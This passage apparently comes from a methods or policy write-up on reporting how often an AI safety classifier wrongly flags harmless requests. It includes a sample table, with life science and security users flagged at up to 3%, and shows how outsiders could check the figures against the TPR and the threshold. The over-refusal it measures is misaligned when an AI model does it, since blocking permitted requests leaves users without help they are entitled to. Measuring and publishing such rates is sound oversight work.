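| Exclusions | Another 4 million requests from customers with zero data retention |
| Labeling method | Two people independently labeled 600 of the 15,000 flags, chosen at random, and a third settled disagreements; 420 were harmless |
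| Result and interval | 0.035%, with a 95% interval from 0.032% to 0.038%, calculated by resampling whole users |
| Worst-affected groups | 3% for life science, which is 0.5% of harmless requests, and 1% for security, which is another 1% |

The developer should also publish the policy and an estimate of the TPR at the same threshold. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether a lower FPR comes from a better classifier, a longer list of forbidden topics or a threshold that misses more attacks.

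If a developer states its exclusions, readers can work out how much they could change the FPR. If the excluded customers had twice the FPR of everyone else, the rate for the whole service would be 0.039% instead of 0.035%. If they had ten times the FPR, it would be 0.072%.

The figures for the worst-affected groups are the easiest to check. An outsider could write 1,000 new life science prompts that are harmless under the published policy and send them through ordinary accounts. If the 3% figure is right and the prompts resemble real ones, the classifier should flag about 30. If it flagged 100, the developer would have to explain the difference. This test alone could not refute the overall figure of 0.035%, because the developer could say that few of its users ask such questions.
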